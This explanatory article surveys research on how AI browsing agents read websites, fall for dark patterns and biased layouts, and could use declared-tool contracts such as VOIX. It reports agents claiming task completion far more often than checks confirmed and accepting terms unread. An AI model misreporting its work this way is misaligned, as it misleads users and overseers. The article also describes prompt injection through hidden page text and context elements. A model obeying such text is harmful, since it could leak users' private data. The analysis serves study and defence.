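# Who controls how AI agents read and use websites: site owners or agent providers

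## What happens when an AI agent uses a website?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in steps and uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose each step. Many agents now work on ordinary websites. A person types a request, and the agent opens pages, searches them, fills in forms and often gets as far as the payment button. Google offers this in its Chrome browser. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists shopping for deals, booking travel and reserving restaurant tables among the uses. OpenAI gives ChatGPT its own browser for similar tasks. The examples in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* include finding flights and reconciling invoices.

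Four parties take part when an AI agent uses a website. The user wants something done. The site owner, which here includes the site's developers, runs the website and decides what it offers. The agent provider supplies the agent and sets how it reads pages and chooses actions. The browser fetches the page, runs its code and draws it on a screen. The browser's maker is sometimes also the agent provider. Google, for example, makes both Chrome and Gemini, the model behind auto browse. A person browsing alone sees the page more or less as the site owner designed it, but when an agent is used, another company's software reads the page first. Site owners and agent providers disagree about who should control how the agent reads the page and what it does next.

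Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room for one night for under €150. The agent finds a double room at €158, or €142 for members of the hotel's free loyalty programme. The hotel states in small type that cancellation is free until 48 hours before arrival and that it charges the full price after that. A box further down the page is already ticked to add travel insurance for €12. If the agent books at the member rate and leaves the box ticked, the user pays €154, which is over the limit.

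### The loop

The agent reads the page, infers what it offers, chooses an action, performs it, checks the result and starts again. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this cycle in the academic and commercial open-source agents they examined in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*. The agent's software collects and condenses the page, combines the result with the user's request and the provider's instructions, and sends everything to the model as a prompt. The model returns the next action, such as a click or typing, and an automation program performs it in the browser. The cycle repeats until the model judges that it has met the user's goal.

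*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's choice of action as a policy, π(aₜ | i, oₜ, past actions, past observations), where aₜ is the action at step t, i is the user's request in plain language, and oₜ is the agent's current observation of the page. The formula has no separate term for the site owner. A site owner, such as a hotel, can therefore influence the agent's choice only through the observations, and the agent provider decides what those include.

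The loop can fail at several points. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) distinguishes observation failures, where the agent gets incomplete information about the page, from grounding failures, where it has the right intention but picks the wrong button. The paper also describes execution failures, where a click misses or a login interrupts the task. An agent with all the information it needs can still choose badly.

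### Three ways of reading a page

An agent can look at a screenshot of a website and interpret the colour, size and position of the elements on it. For example, an agent will probably treat a big Delete button with more caution than a small Help link, according to Kulikowski and More in Google's guide *Build agent-friendly websites*. Screenshots also work almost everywhere. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents across desktop, mobile and web software, uses them as its main input because not every application exposes clean structured data.

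A screenshot shows only what is on the screen, so it leaves out options inside a closed menu and anything below the visible area until the agent scrolls. If the hotel puts its cancellation terms behind a link, a screenshot agent may never see them. Screenshot agents also struggle with small targets. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), the founder of a company that makes such an agent, describes calendars with day cells only 24 pixels wide. In October 2025 he watched ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser at the time, spend several minutes failing to pick the right date.

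The second source is the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. It shows which elements belong together, so an agent can tell that a "Book" button sits inside the listing for the double room. Vardanyan found a single text field that took more than 100 lines of HTML, the code in which pages are written. Lù and colleagues put large DOMs at over a million tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge by. They estimated that a 20-step task could cost about $40 at $2 per million tokens. Providers therefore trim the tree, but a rule that suits most sites may remove a line the agent needs on a particular site. Even in the full tree, a plain container that the site's code has turned into a button may not look like a button.

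*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that DOM-based agents can also take in text that is hidden, off-screen or visually played down. On the hotel page, that text might be a useful detail of the cancellation terms or last month's price left behind in the code. It might also be a prompt injection, an attack that places text where an agent will read it and follow it as an instruction. For example, an attacker might use white letters on a white background to hide a command to forward the user's private emails.

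The accessibility tree is a shorter summary of the page that browsers build for screen readers and other assistive technology. It records each element's type, name and state. In a wiki page reproduced in *TimeWarp* (2026), a link that takes several pieces of code in the HTML becomes a single line in the tree, which gives its name and marks it as clickable. Vardanyan's 100-line text field shrinks to two entries. In *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready*, Google's Chrome team calls the tree the primary data model that agents rely on.

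The accessibility tree's quality depends on how carefully the site's developers labelled the page's elements, and many were not careful. Vardanyan reports unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders, and help text that the code never connects to the field it explains. An agent may click something behind an open dialog because the tree did not show that the dialog covered it. Agent software can also remove information from the tree. *Region4Web* (2026) describes how BrowserGym, a research toolkit, removes unnamed containers, which flattens grouped items into one list. If the hotel page lists five rooms, the agent could then be unable to tell which room the words "members' price" describe.

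Kulikowski and More say that modern agents combine these sources by taking a clean list of elements from the DOM and the accessibility tree and checking it against the screenshot. They call screenshots slow and expensive, best kept as a backup, while Lù and colleagues call them token-efficient. The two groups are probably making different comparisons, since a screenshot uses fewer tokens than a full DOM but more than a trimmed tree.

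It is hard to tell from outside which mix of inputs an agent uses. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* told developers that Atlas interpreted pages through the labels written for screen readers, while Vardanyan's tests suggested that it worked from screenshots. Atlas may well have used both. OpenAI has since dropped Atlas and moved its agent functions into other ChatGPT products. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as its last day. Developers who had tuned their sites for Atlas then had to guess how the agents in those other products read pages.

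Site owners have some influence over how agents read their sites. Elnaffar and Rashidi built two versions of one online shop, with the same products, prices and stock, and ran three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast) through five tasks on each. Agents fully succeeded in 74 of 150 runs on the ordinary version and in 134 of 150 on the version with clearer labels and machine-readable product data. The improved shop also had extra evidence pages and clearer product information, so the gain did not come from labels alone. The models were well behind today's best, so the gap may now be smaller. A site can go further by offering declared tools, which are named actions that run the site's own code and leave the agent much less to guess.

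### Who sent the visitor, and where it runs

Automated programs have visited websites for decades. The most familiar are crawlers, which collect pages in bulk to build a search index or, more recently, to train a model. A user-directed agent visits because a person has just asked it to do something on the site. Providers use different names for crawlers and user-directed agents in the requests they send. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training material, OAI-SearchBot for its search features, and ChatGPT-User for visits that a user triggers. Google similarly has a category called "user-triggered fetchers", which includes Google-Agent, the label for agents that run on Google's servers and act on a user's request. Both companies apply robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask automated visitors to keep away, less strictly to user-directed visits.

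The distinction depends on who started the visit, not on how much traffic it causes. An agent comparing forty hotels for one user can cause a lot. Lù and colleagues warn that repeated page loads by agents can slow a site down for everyone, and that rules written against crawlers will shut out agents that serve as assistive technology.

Where the agent runs matters just as much to the hotel. A local agent works in a browser on the user's device, while a remote agent works in a browser on the provider's servers. OpenAI has both, and its *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes how they differ. The Chrome extension uses the person's existing profile, open tabs and sign-ins. The desktop app's built-in browser runs on the same device but keeps a separate state. The cloud browser is remote and has its own cookies and sessions.

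Two agents given the same request can get different hotel results. An agent working in a member's signed-in Chrome finds the room at €142, while a remote agent that has never signed in finds it at €158 and may report that nothing fits the budget. Some products can switch from a local to a remote browser during a task. Google says its Gemini Spark agent might do this if the user's computer shuts down, and that the remote browser stops when a site requires a sign-in. Page data can leave the user's machine even when the browser is local. TechSpot reported that auto browse streams the agent's page interactions to Google's servers, where Gemini models process them.

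### Who decides what in the hotel booking

The table goes through the booking in order.

| Decision | When a person browses | When an agent browses |
|---|---|---|
| Which hotel sites to open | The user | The agent, unless the user names a site |
| Whether to admit the visitor | The site owner | The site owner, who may treat agents differently |
| Which parts of the page to read | The user, guided by the site's layout | The agent, within the reading method its provider has set |
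| Whether a 48-hour limit still counts as "refundable" | The user | The agent, unless it stops to ask |
| Whether to join the loyalty programme for the €142 price | The user | The user, if the provider's rules hand this step back; otherwise the agent |
| Whether to keep the €12 insurance | The site owner sets the default; the user can change it | The site owner sets the default; the agent can change it |
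| Whether the €150 limit includes extras | The user | The agent, unless it stops to ask |
| Whether to pay | The user | The user, if the provider's safeguards work as intended |
| What the user sees before paying | The site owner, who designs the page | The agent provider, unless the user opens the page |

Users used to make most of the decisions that an agent takes over, and providers return some of them to the user at the end of a task. Google's agent may ask the user to take over for payments, new accounts and accepting terms of service, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. The agent decides what "refundable" means earlier, before anything is binding, and may do so without asking the user. Google also tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

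The insurance box is the best-studied item on the list. Researchers class it as a dark pattern, a page design that steers people into choices they did not intend. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) added dark patterns to 55 live shopping and travel sites and gave similar tasks to 29 people and five agents. Both groups avoided pre-selected options less than half the time. They did no better with hidden information, which suggests that agents would often miss the cancellation notice too. Ersoy and colleagues, whose test shop added a warranty to the cart without asking, found that agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average, and that more capable agents were more vulnerable.

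Leading agents in *DECEPTICON* (2025) completed more than 99% of the tasks once the researchers removed the dark patterns, so a lack of basic skill does not explain their susceptibility. How an agent reads a page also seems to matter, since most of the agents that Ersoy and colleagues tested became more susceptible when they could see screenshots. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) distinguishes an agent that never notices a pre-ticked box from one that notices it but leaves it ticked. Better page reading would help the first agent, but the second needs a better idea of what the user wants. All these tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

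### Four meanings of control

People who argue about control over agents often mean different things by the word, and the hotel could have one kind without the others.

Control over entry is the power to decide whether an agent may use a site. OpenAI leaves this decision to the site, at least for its cloud browser. For example, a hotel's site can block the cloud browser even though the same page opens in the user's own browser.

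Control over interpretation is control over what the agent takes the page to mean, for instance that €142 is a price this user can get. The agent provider has most of this control because it chooses the reading method and the model. The hotel can use good labels to make the page easier to interpret correctly, but it cannot require the agent to use them.

Control over an agent's actions is more divided. The hotel's code determines what a click on "Book" does and which steps come before it. The provider decides which of those steps its agent will take on its own, and the user can stop the agent or take over.

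The last kind of control is over what the user is shown. Someone who books directly is shown the hotel's photographs, its cancellation notice and the ticked box, while someone who sends an agent may see one line in a chat window asking them to approve a refundable double room for €154. The hotel did not write that line, and the user cannot tell from it that €12 of the price is insurance or that the refund period ends two days before arrival.

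## What does a site owner lose when the agent provider interprets the page?

The designers of a hotel's booking page decide which rooms come first, where the cancellation terms appear and what a guest has to confirm before paying. An agent may ignore all of that. *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) argues that outside agents bypass the workflows a site's developers have planned, and that the agent provider alone decides how to interpret the page's functions. Developers also have no standard way, according to the paper, to tell an agent which actions are safe or which data it should leave alone. Schultze and colleagues have a reason to put the problem strongly, because they propose VOIX, a framework through which a site declares what agents can do and see, as the remedy. They do not measure the problem, but other researchers' experiments, most of them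 on shopping agents, allow at least a partial test of these claims.

### Steps, warnings and approvals

A hotel might place its cancellation terms on a page between the list of rooms and the payment form so that every guest sees them. An agent that opens web addresses directly could skip that page. The hotel can prevent this with code that refuses to load the payment form until the visitor has submitted the terms page, but it cannot make the agent pass the terms on to the user.

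Consent screens have the same weakness. *DECEPTICON*, the Stanford test of agents on deceptive pages, quotes the reasoning of an agent that had been told to watch for deceptive designs. On reaching some terms and conditions, the agent remarked that "nobody reads these" and moved to accept them. Plenty of people also accept terms unread, but they have at least seen the screen. Someone who sent an agent may never learn that they agreed to anything, unless the provider hands that step back to them.

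Many sites add confirmation steps to prevent mistakes, but these can stop an agent from finishing a task. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a web application in which agents had to grant a permission, such as access to photos or a location, to complete their task. Adding two confirmation boxes after the correct choice cut task completion from 96% to 72% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older open model, but only from 100% to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, so this problem may be shrinking.

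Approval steps also need to suit the business. Schultze and colleagues compare an online bank with a news article and argue that providers can only guess from outside which steps need approval. A bank might want customers to confirm a new payee on a second device, while reading an article needs no approval. A general rule such as "ask before every payment" would miss a change of address at the bank, which involves no payment but could help a thief.

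A provider's safeguards can clash with the site's. Wang and colleagues used a separate copy of GPT-6 Luna to check the agent's choices and block any action outside a policy inferred from the user's request. With this check in place, task completion on the pages with two confirmation boxes fell from 96% to 36%. Each run allowed only 14 actions, so some agents may have run out of actions.

### Private data and knowledge of visitors

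A bank customer might ask an agent when the last rent payment left the account. The page with the answer also shows the balance, the account number and a payment to a clinic. If the agent's model runs on the provider's servers, the agent may send the provider all of this information. Schultze and colleagues warn that private messages, financial details and other data could leave a page this way without the user's explicit consent.

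They report no actual leak, and the customer chose to use the agent. But the customer asked only about the rent, and the bank had no say in how much of the page went to the model. A model on the user's device would keep the data there, but the smallest model Wang and colleagues tested, which is closer to what such a device could run, made more mistakes with permissions than GPT-6 Luna.

The hotel also learns less about its visitors. When people browse, the site's records show which rooms they opened, how long they stayed and where they gave up. An agent might read one page and leave. If it left because it saw only the €158 price and missed the member rate, the hotel couldn't tell that from its records. The provider can, because it has the user's request, the €150 limit and the model's reasoning.

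VOIX would not give the hotel this knowledge either, because the user's words go to the model and never reach the site. Schultze and colleagues designed it this way to protect users from site owners as well as from providers.

### Advertising and add-ons

Retailers have a financial reason to want people on their pages. Goswami (2026) reports in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Amazon banned Meta's Muse assistant, while Shopify, which supplies software to online shops, welcomed it. He expects retailers like Amazon to protect their access to human attention, which they sell to advertisers and use to pitch extra purchases. A hotel has a similar but smaller interest, since a guest who never sees its page will not notice the offer of breakfast or a late checkout.

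Agents use some of the information in advertisements. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) tested agents on a hotel-booking page and found that they generally favoured text that matched the user's request. When a banner combined a picture with a button, agents often mentioned the banner's details in their recommendation but chose a hotel from the ordinary list. The advertiser's message could therefore reach the user without a click that the site could charge for.

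Some of this loss is technical. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports that agents reliably clicked ads they had previously ignored after off-screen text, accessibility labels and image descriptions were added. But off-screen text can also hide prompt injections, and a provider that removes it to protect users might remove the advertisers' labels too.

Advertising may instead move to the agent provider. According to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content inside AI assistants. On an ordinary page, people can scroll past sponsored results or block ads, although many struggle to recognise ads even there. If sponsored answers become common, the hotel could end up paying the provider for attention its own page used to attract.

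### How shopping agents choose

If providers fully controlled interpretation, changing a page's layout and labels would have little effect on what agents buy. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, including staplers and washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page with random positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then used screenshots of the pages to pick a product for a typical shopper.

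The researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product j a score Vⱼ, the sum of the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, plus an effect for the product itself. The agent picks product j with probability exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ), summing over all eight products. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.897 to the score, which multiplies exp(Vⱼ) by about 6.7. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, the badge would raise that chance to 42.6%.

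The table gives the estimates of Allouah and colleagues for a product that starts with a 10% chance.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The "Sponsored" label made products slightly less likely to be selected, although advertisers may still gain overall because they usually also pay for a better position. Position mattered a great deal. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made selection about five times as likely. These effects persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list of product data, so they did not depend on the page's appearance. An instruction to ignore position hardly reduced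 them.

Agents may respond to a page more strongly than people do. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models chose between two products, and had 30 people make 1,500 choices between the same pairs. A higher rating made people about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and made 14 of the 17 models at least 30 points more likely to do so. Persuasive lines such as "This product is a best seller!" increased that likelihood by an average of 9.9 points for people and by 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4. The human sample was small, and only the persuasive lines had a statistically significant effect on people's choices.

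On this evidence the complaint is too strong for online shops, where owners keep a lot of influence over agents. How much depends on what the user has said. When Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the persuasive lines lost nearly all their effect, but agents told that the user valued experts highly followed the lines almost every time. The hotel has less chance of persuading the agent of its guest, who asked for a refundable room under €150, than the agent of someone who just wants "a nice hotel".

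### The same page, different models

In the mock shop, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured products in the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 those in the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash those in the two on the right. A seller who pays for the top left corner is therefore buying a position that only some agents favour. The models also differed in which products they chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two each chose it about 25% of the time.

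A provider can change these preferences without telling anyone. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, which shifted sales between products in the mock shop. A real seller would have seen orders rise or fall with no change to the page, the price or the competition.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such differences in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed agents two matched pairs of headphones, added a sentence to the description of one and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. The extra price is what the sentence is worth to a seller. A claim that the headphones were the best-selling, chosen by over 10,000 customers, was worth 12.9% of the price with GPT-4o, 13.4% with Llama 3.3 70B and only 1.8% with Claude Sonnet. A recommendation by audio experts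 was worth 19.8%, 14.0% and 1.6% respectively.

These figures reflect both the sentence's effect and the model's sensitivity to price. Buecheler and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet's low figure for the expert recommendation to a strong reaction to price, since at equal prices the sentence did make it more likely to choose the product. The models differed more clearly in their response to the warning "Only a few left in stock". At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the warning 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 19%. A hotel that writes "only two rooms left" might attract one company's agent and put off another's, although the study covered only headphones and coffee machines.

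Agents' choices also vary less than people's and concentrate on a few products, according to early findings collected in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026). In the mock shop, no model ever chose some of the stapler brands. Models differ from each other, but everyone who gives the same model a vague request gets much the same judgement. A brand that appeals to one shopper in ten can survive on human customers and still sell nothing through a popular agent, so the provider's choice of model matters more to sellers than any single customer's taste.

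### Would users want the lost design back?

Some of what an agent bypasses is no loss to users. Some guests are glad to hear about breakfast, but few want the hotel to tick the €12 insurance box for them. If agents reliably unticked it, the hotel would lose income and its guests would be better off. When site owners complain that agents bypass their workflows, they are sometimes defending designs like this one.

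The agents of 2025 were worse than people at avoiding deceptive design. *DECEPTICON* contains 700 tasks, 600 on generated pages and 100 on saved copies of real sites. On the generated pages, the deceptive designs worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time, depending on the agent, and on people 31% of the time. The gap was widest for social proof, such as dubious claims about how many others are buying, which swayed agents in 60% to 94% of cases and people in 18%. It was much smaller for hidden extras like the insurance box, which worked on people 55% of the time and on the best agent 50% of the time.

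More capable models did not resist deceptive designs better. Among four sizes of the same Qwen model, the designs' success rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. Longer reasoning could also make a model easier to deceive. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to buy the best air fryer and saw a pop-up warning that one air fryer would soon be gone. With a small reasoning budget, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With a large budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the urgency might indicate a worthwhile product and bought the advertised one.

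Warnings only partly protected agents from deceptive designs. In *DECEPTICON*, describing the designs to the agent in advance made them 12% less effective on average, and having a second model point them out made them 28.6% less effective. Ersoy and colleagues got a reduction of about 32% with increasingly specific warnings. A shop that relied on deceptive design would have lost little to these agents and might have gained.

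Newer results are more encouraging, at least for strong models. Wang and colleagues measured how often agents granted only the permission a task needed. GPT-6 Luna did so 88% of the time on neutral pages, but only 40% of the time when the page highlighted and preselected a broader permission. It still completed every task, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would not have noticed the problem.

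The researchers then told the agent to work out which permission the task required and check its choice against that. GPT-6 Luna's figure rose to 98%. The same instruction left Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, at 26%. The test covered permissions, not ticked insurance boxes, but it suggests that providers of strong agents could remove much of the problem with one extra check. Site owners cannot require that check, and owners who profit from the ticked box have no reason to want it.

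### What owners can still change

Owners can affect how well agents perform by changing the page. In Elnaffar and Rashidi's two-shop experiment, clearer labels and machine-readable data almost doubled the number of fully successful runs, but the improvement was very uneven. The success rate rose from 23% to 100% for extracting product details and from 17% to 93% for comparing products, but only from 73% to 80% for looking up a store policy, a difference that could be chance. The policy result is probably the most relevant to a hotel worried about its cancellation terms.

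Wording can matter as much as structure. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of cases, but the gains in the rest were large, reaching 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buying agent. Cherep and colleagues report that plausible edits to product images also shift the choices of models that process images.

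Owners can use the same influence to protect users, though a default that helps one agent can hinder another. When Wang and colleagues preselected the narrowest sufficient permission, GPT-6 Luna granted the right one every time, compared with 88% of the time on neutral pages. But with the same default, Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed only 64% of its tasks, compared with 96% on neutral pages.

All of this requires trial and error. A developer who redesigns a page for people can watch how they use it. To do the same for agents, the hotel would have to test every major provider's model and repeat the tests after each update, and it might still not know which model is making a particular visit. Large booking sites could probably afford that, but a family-run hotel could not. Both can move the 48-hour limit next to the price, where an agent is more likely to read it, but they can't require the agent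 to mention it before the guest approves the booking.

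## What would an explicit contract between a site and an agent contain?

A hotel that relies on layout and labels depends on every provider's agent to interpret them correctly. With an explicit contract, the hotel would state in machine-readable form what an agent can do on its site and what the agent should know first. The term comes from programming, where a contract is a precise description of what a piece of code requires and delivers, so it need not be legally binding. VOIX, the framework that Schultze and colleagues built in Darmstadt, is a useful place to start because it has working code and a study of developers who used it.

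### Two new elements

Web pages consist of HTML elements such as paragraphs and buttons, and VOIX adds two more. One of them, the tool element, declares a single action an agent can take. VOIX's *Documentation* requires each tool to have a name and a plain-language description. Developers can also list a tool's inputs, give each a type such as text or number, and mark which ones are required. The hotel could declare a tool called book_room with inputs for the room, the date and the number of nights, plus a yes-or-no input for insurance.

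A context element holds plain text about the current state of the page. The hotel's might read "Double room €158, or €142 for loyalty members. Free cancellation until 48 hours before arrival." The page's code can update this text after a change, such as the guest selecting another room.

Tools work through events, the signals a page's code receives when something happens, such as a click. When an agent uses a tool, the tool element receives a call event containing the inputs, and the site's own code carries out the action. If the developer has added a return attribute to the tool, the agent waits for a return event, in which the site reports a result or an error. The agent no longer has to find the date picker, click the right cell and check the screen.

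In VOIX, Schultze and colleagues divide the work among three parties. The website declares its tools and context and runs the code behind them. The browser agent, a program in the user's browser, finds the declarations, passes them to a model and fires the call events. The inference provider runs the model, which chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. In auto browse, Google does the last two jobs, but VOIX separates them so that users can choose their own model. Its browser agent is a Chrome extension that can connect to any model service compatible with OpenAI's interface, or to a model on the user's computer.

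### A task list from declaration to result

VOIX's *Todo List Demo* shows the whole process on a small page. The page declares four tools: add_task, complete_task, delete_task and clear_completed. One context element contains the number of tasks and their IDs, and a second contains each task's title, ID, status and priority. Suppose the user types a request to add a high-priority task called "Review documentation".

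1. The extension puts the text of both context elements in front of the request and sends it to the model along with the list of tools.
2. The model picks add_task and fills in the title and the priority.
3. The extension fires a call event on the add_task element with those two values.
4. The page's code creates a task with the ID task-1, then redraws the visible list and both context elements.
5. The code fires a return event with the new ID and a note that it added the task. The extension passes this to the model, which tells the user what happened.

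If the user later asks to delete the second task, the model can find its ID in the context and call delete_task. The contract covers deletion less fully. The delete_task element has no return attribute, so the agent gets no direct confirmation, and the page's code does nothing if the ID is wrong. The model might then report a deletion that never happened. The page also doesn't ask the user to confirm before deleting a task.

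A developer could fix both problems in the site's own code. But the documentation lists only three attributes for a tool (name, description and return), and none marks an action as irreversible or in need of approval. Schultze and colleagues aimed to let developers define which tools are safety-critical, but so far a developer can only write this in the description and hope that the model acts on it.

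### What each party can see

VOIX keeps the user's words from the website, but the site still receives the inputs to each tool, which can reveal a lot about the user. A hotel that wanted to know its guests' budgets could add a "maximum price" input to its search tool, and many agents would probably fill it in.

The provider receives the declared context and tools but not the rest of the page. A bank could declare the date of the last rent payment and leave out a payment to a clinic. Users can also switch off individual context elements in VOIX's extension. These protections work only if the browser agent reads nothing but the declarations. The extension finds them by running a script inside the page, and another agent could use the same access to read everything else.

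The context element can also carry instructions. VOIX's own documentation site uses it to tell the model to be concise and to use the navigation tool only when the user explicitly asks. Those instructions are harmless, but a hotel could use the element to tell the model to recommend travel insurance. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) explains that agents interpret data with the same machinery they use for instructions, so any text that arrives through an interface can act as a command. An explicit contract therefore gives attackers another place for prompt injection.

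### The two arrangements VOIX rejects

Schultze and colleagues present VOIX as an alternative to two existing arrangements. In one, the website runs its own chatbot and controls everything the chatbot can do, but it also collects the conversation and may use it in ways the user can't see. The site has to pay for the model too, whereas with VOIX the user or the provider pays.

In the other arrangement, a provider supplies a universal agent, such as Claude for Chrome or Perplexity's Comet browser, that infers everything from the page. Schultze and colleagues blame this arrangement for owners' loss of control. They give less weight to its main advantage, that it works on sites whose owners have done nothing to support it. VOIX's extension can use only sites that have adopted VOIX.

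A site that runs its own private assistant still has to write declarations. *EmbeWebAgent* (2026) describes an agent built into a company's own software. The agent depends on accurate accessibility labels and a list of the functions available on each page, and developers maintain both by hand. Each function has a name, a stated purpose and a set of inputs, much like a VOIX tool. Planned adapters would let outside agents use the same list, so a company could start with its own assistant and open the declarations to others later.

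### Sixteen developers and eleven tasks

Schultze and colleagues tested VOIX at a three-day hackathon. Sixteen people, with web development experience from none to advanced, attended a workshop and then worked in teams of two or three to build six applications: a graphic design studio, a fitness planner, a soundscape mixer, a project management board, a flashcard maker and a fantasy character creator. In the design studio, a user could click on a shape and say "rotate this by 45 degrees". Teams often made tools available only when they were relevant. For example, the studio offered its editing tools only after the user had selected an object.

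Participants gave VOIX a mean score of 72.34 (standard deviation 14.82) on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Schultze and colleagues call this good because it is above the industry average of 68, but with 16 people the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so VOIX may be no easier to use than average. The organisers were there to help, every team won some prize money, and no comparison group built the same applications another way. The study does show that developers can learn to write such contracts within days. Participants found it harder to decide which actions should have a tool, and some settled for basic ones such as creating and deleting items.

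The researchers then timed 11 tasks on three of the applications, comparing VOIX with Comet and with BrowserGym, the research toolkit. They measured the time from the request until the change appeared on the screen. The table shows seven of the tasks, including every failure.

| Task | VOIX | Comet | BrowserGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a blue triangle | 2.32 s | 27.21 s | 25.29 s |
| Rotate the green triangle by 90° | 1.11 s | 89.12 s | Failed |
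| Create a week's training plan | 14.38 s | 229.52 s | 1,271.00 s |
| Start day 1 of the plan | 1.07 s | Failed | 26.27 s |
| Show workout statistics | 0.91 s | 10.42 s | 5.79 s |
| Report on tasks in progress | 1.30 s | 4.43 s | 6.90 s |
| Copy a task to another project | 2.67 s | 61.94 s | Failed |

VOIX was at least three times as fast as either rival on every task and never needed a second attempt. Schultze and colleagues judge the rivals against research in which an action feels instantaneous if it takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. VOIX also missed that standard, with a best time of 0.91 seconds.

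The size of the gap is uncertain. Each reported time comes from a single successful run, and the three systems used different models. VOIX ran on Qwen3-235B-A22B, BrowserGym ran on GPT-5-mini, and Comet was the public version of 4 September 2025. The teams had also built the applications for VOIX in a few days and had no particular reason to make the buttons and menus easy for other agents to use. Above all, the test compared VOIX's own extension with agents that worked out their actions from the page, so it is not evidence that an outside agent would use or obey the declarations, or that site owners would gain control over such an agent.

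### Declared actions compared with clicking

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) compared the two methods more evenly in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*. They gave four models the same shopping tasks in four mock shops with a total of 4,421 product offers. Some agents clicked through the pages, while others called functions for searching, filling a cart and checking out. The shops offered these functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software.

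The functions improved speed much more than the completion rate. Average time per task fell from 291 seconds to 62 and cost from $0.52 to $0.27, but the completion rate rose only from 57% to 62%. Part of that rise may come from the search engine behind the functions, which was more sophisticated than the shops' ordinary search box. On carts and checkouts, the tasks closest to a hotel booking, which method worked better depended on the model. GPT-5 completed 93% of them with functions and 67% by clicking, while GPT-4.1 completed 73% with functions and 100% by clicking.

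How well the functions work also depends on who writes them. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. Functions written by people improved every model's results, raising GPT-5-mini's success rate from 19.3% to 38.9%. Functions written by another model reliably helped only agents clearly weaker than that model. GPT-5's success rate fell from 52.9% to 50.9% when it used functions written by GPT-5-mini.

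This supports having people who know the site write the contract, but the same study shows how well an agent can do by clicking. GPT-5 reached that 52.9% without functions, in agent software that let it see the DOM and screenshots. With the human-written functions it reached 49.9%, in different software that gave it no screenshots. A provider might therefore gain as much from improving its own agent as from waiting for site owners to declare their tools.

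Functions reduced the number of tokens agents used in Steiner and colleagues' shops but increased it in all three systems that Lou and colleagues tested. The likely reason for the difference is the number of functions. The human-written set averaged 437 per website, and the agent had to search through them before it could act. Offering tools only when they are relevant, as the hackathon teams did, would help to avoid this.

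Owners can also get much of the benefit from an ordinary page. *Affora* (2026) reports a series of repairs in which correcting how a page's code described its controls raised agents' success from 43% to 67%. Exposing the available choices and the current state raised it to 90%. The second repair gives an agent much the same information as a context element, without a new standard.

Clicking is also getting cheaper. Lù and colleagues estimated a cost of $40 per task in 2025, while GPT-5.6 Luna attempted 152 tasks in *WebPageBench* (2026) for $3.23, or about two cents each. The *WebPageBench* tasks may have been simpler, but cost alone is now a weaker argument for contracts.

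Reliability is a better argument. GPT-5.6 Luna signalled that it had finished 99.3% of those tasks, but checks confirmed success in only 70.4%. A return event would show the agent directly whether a booking had gone through, if the site's code reported it correctly.

### The size of a tool and the work of upkeep

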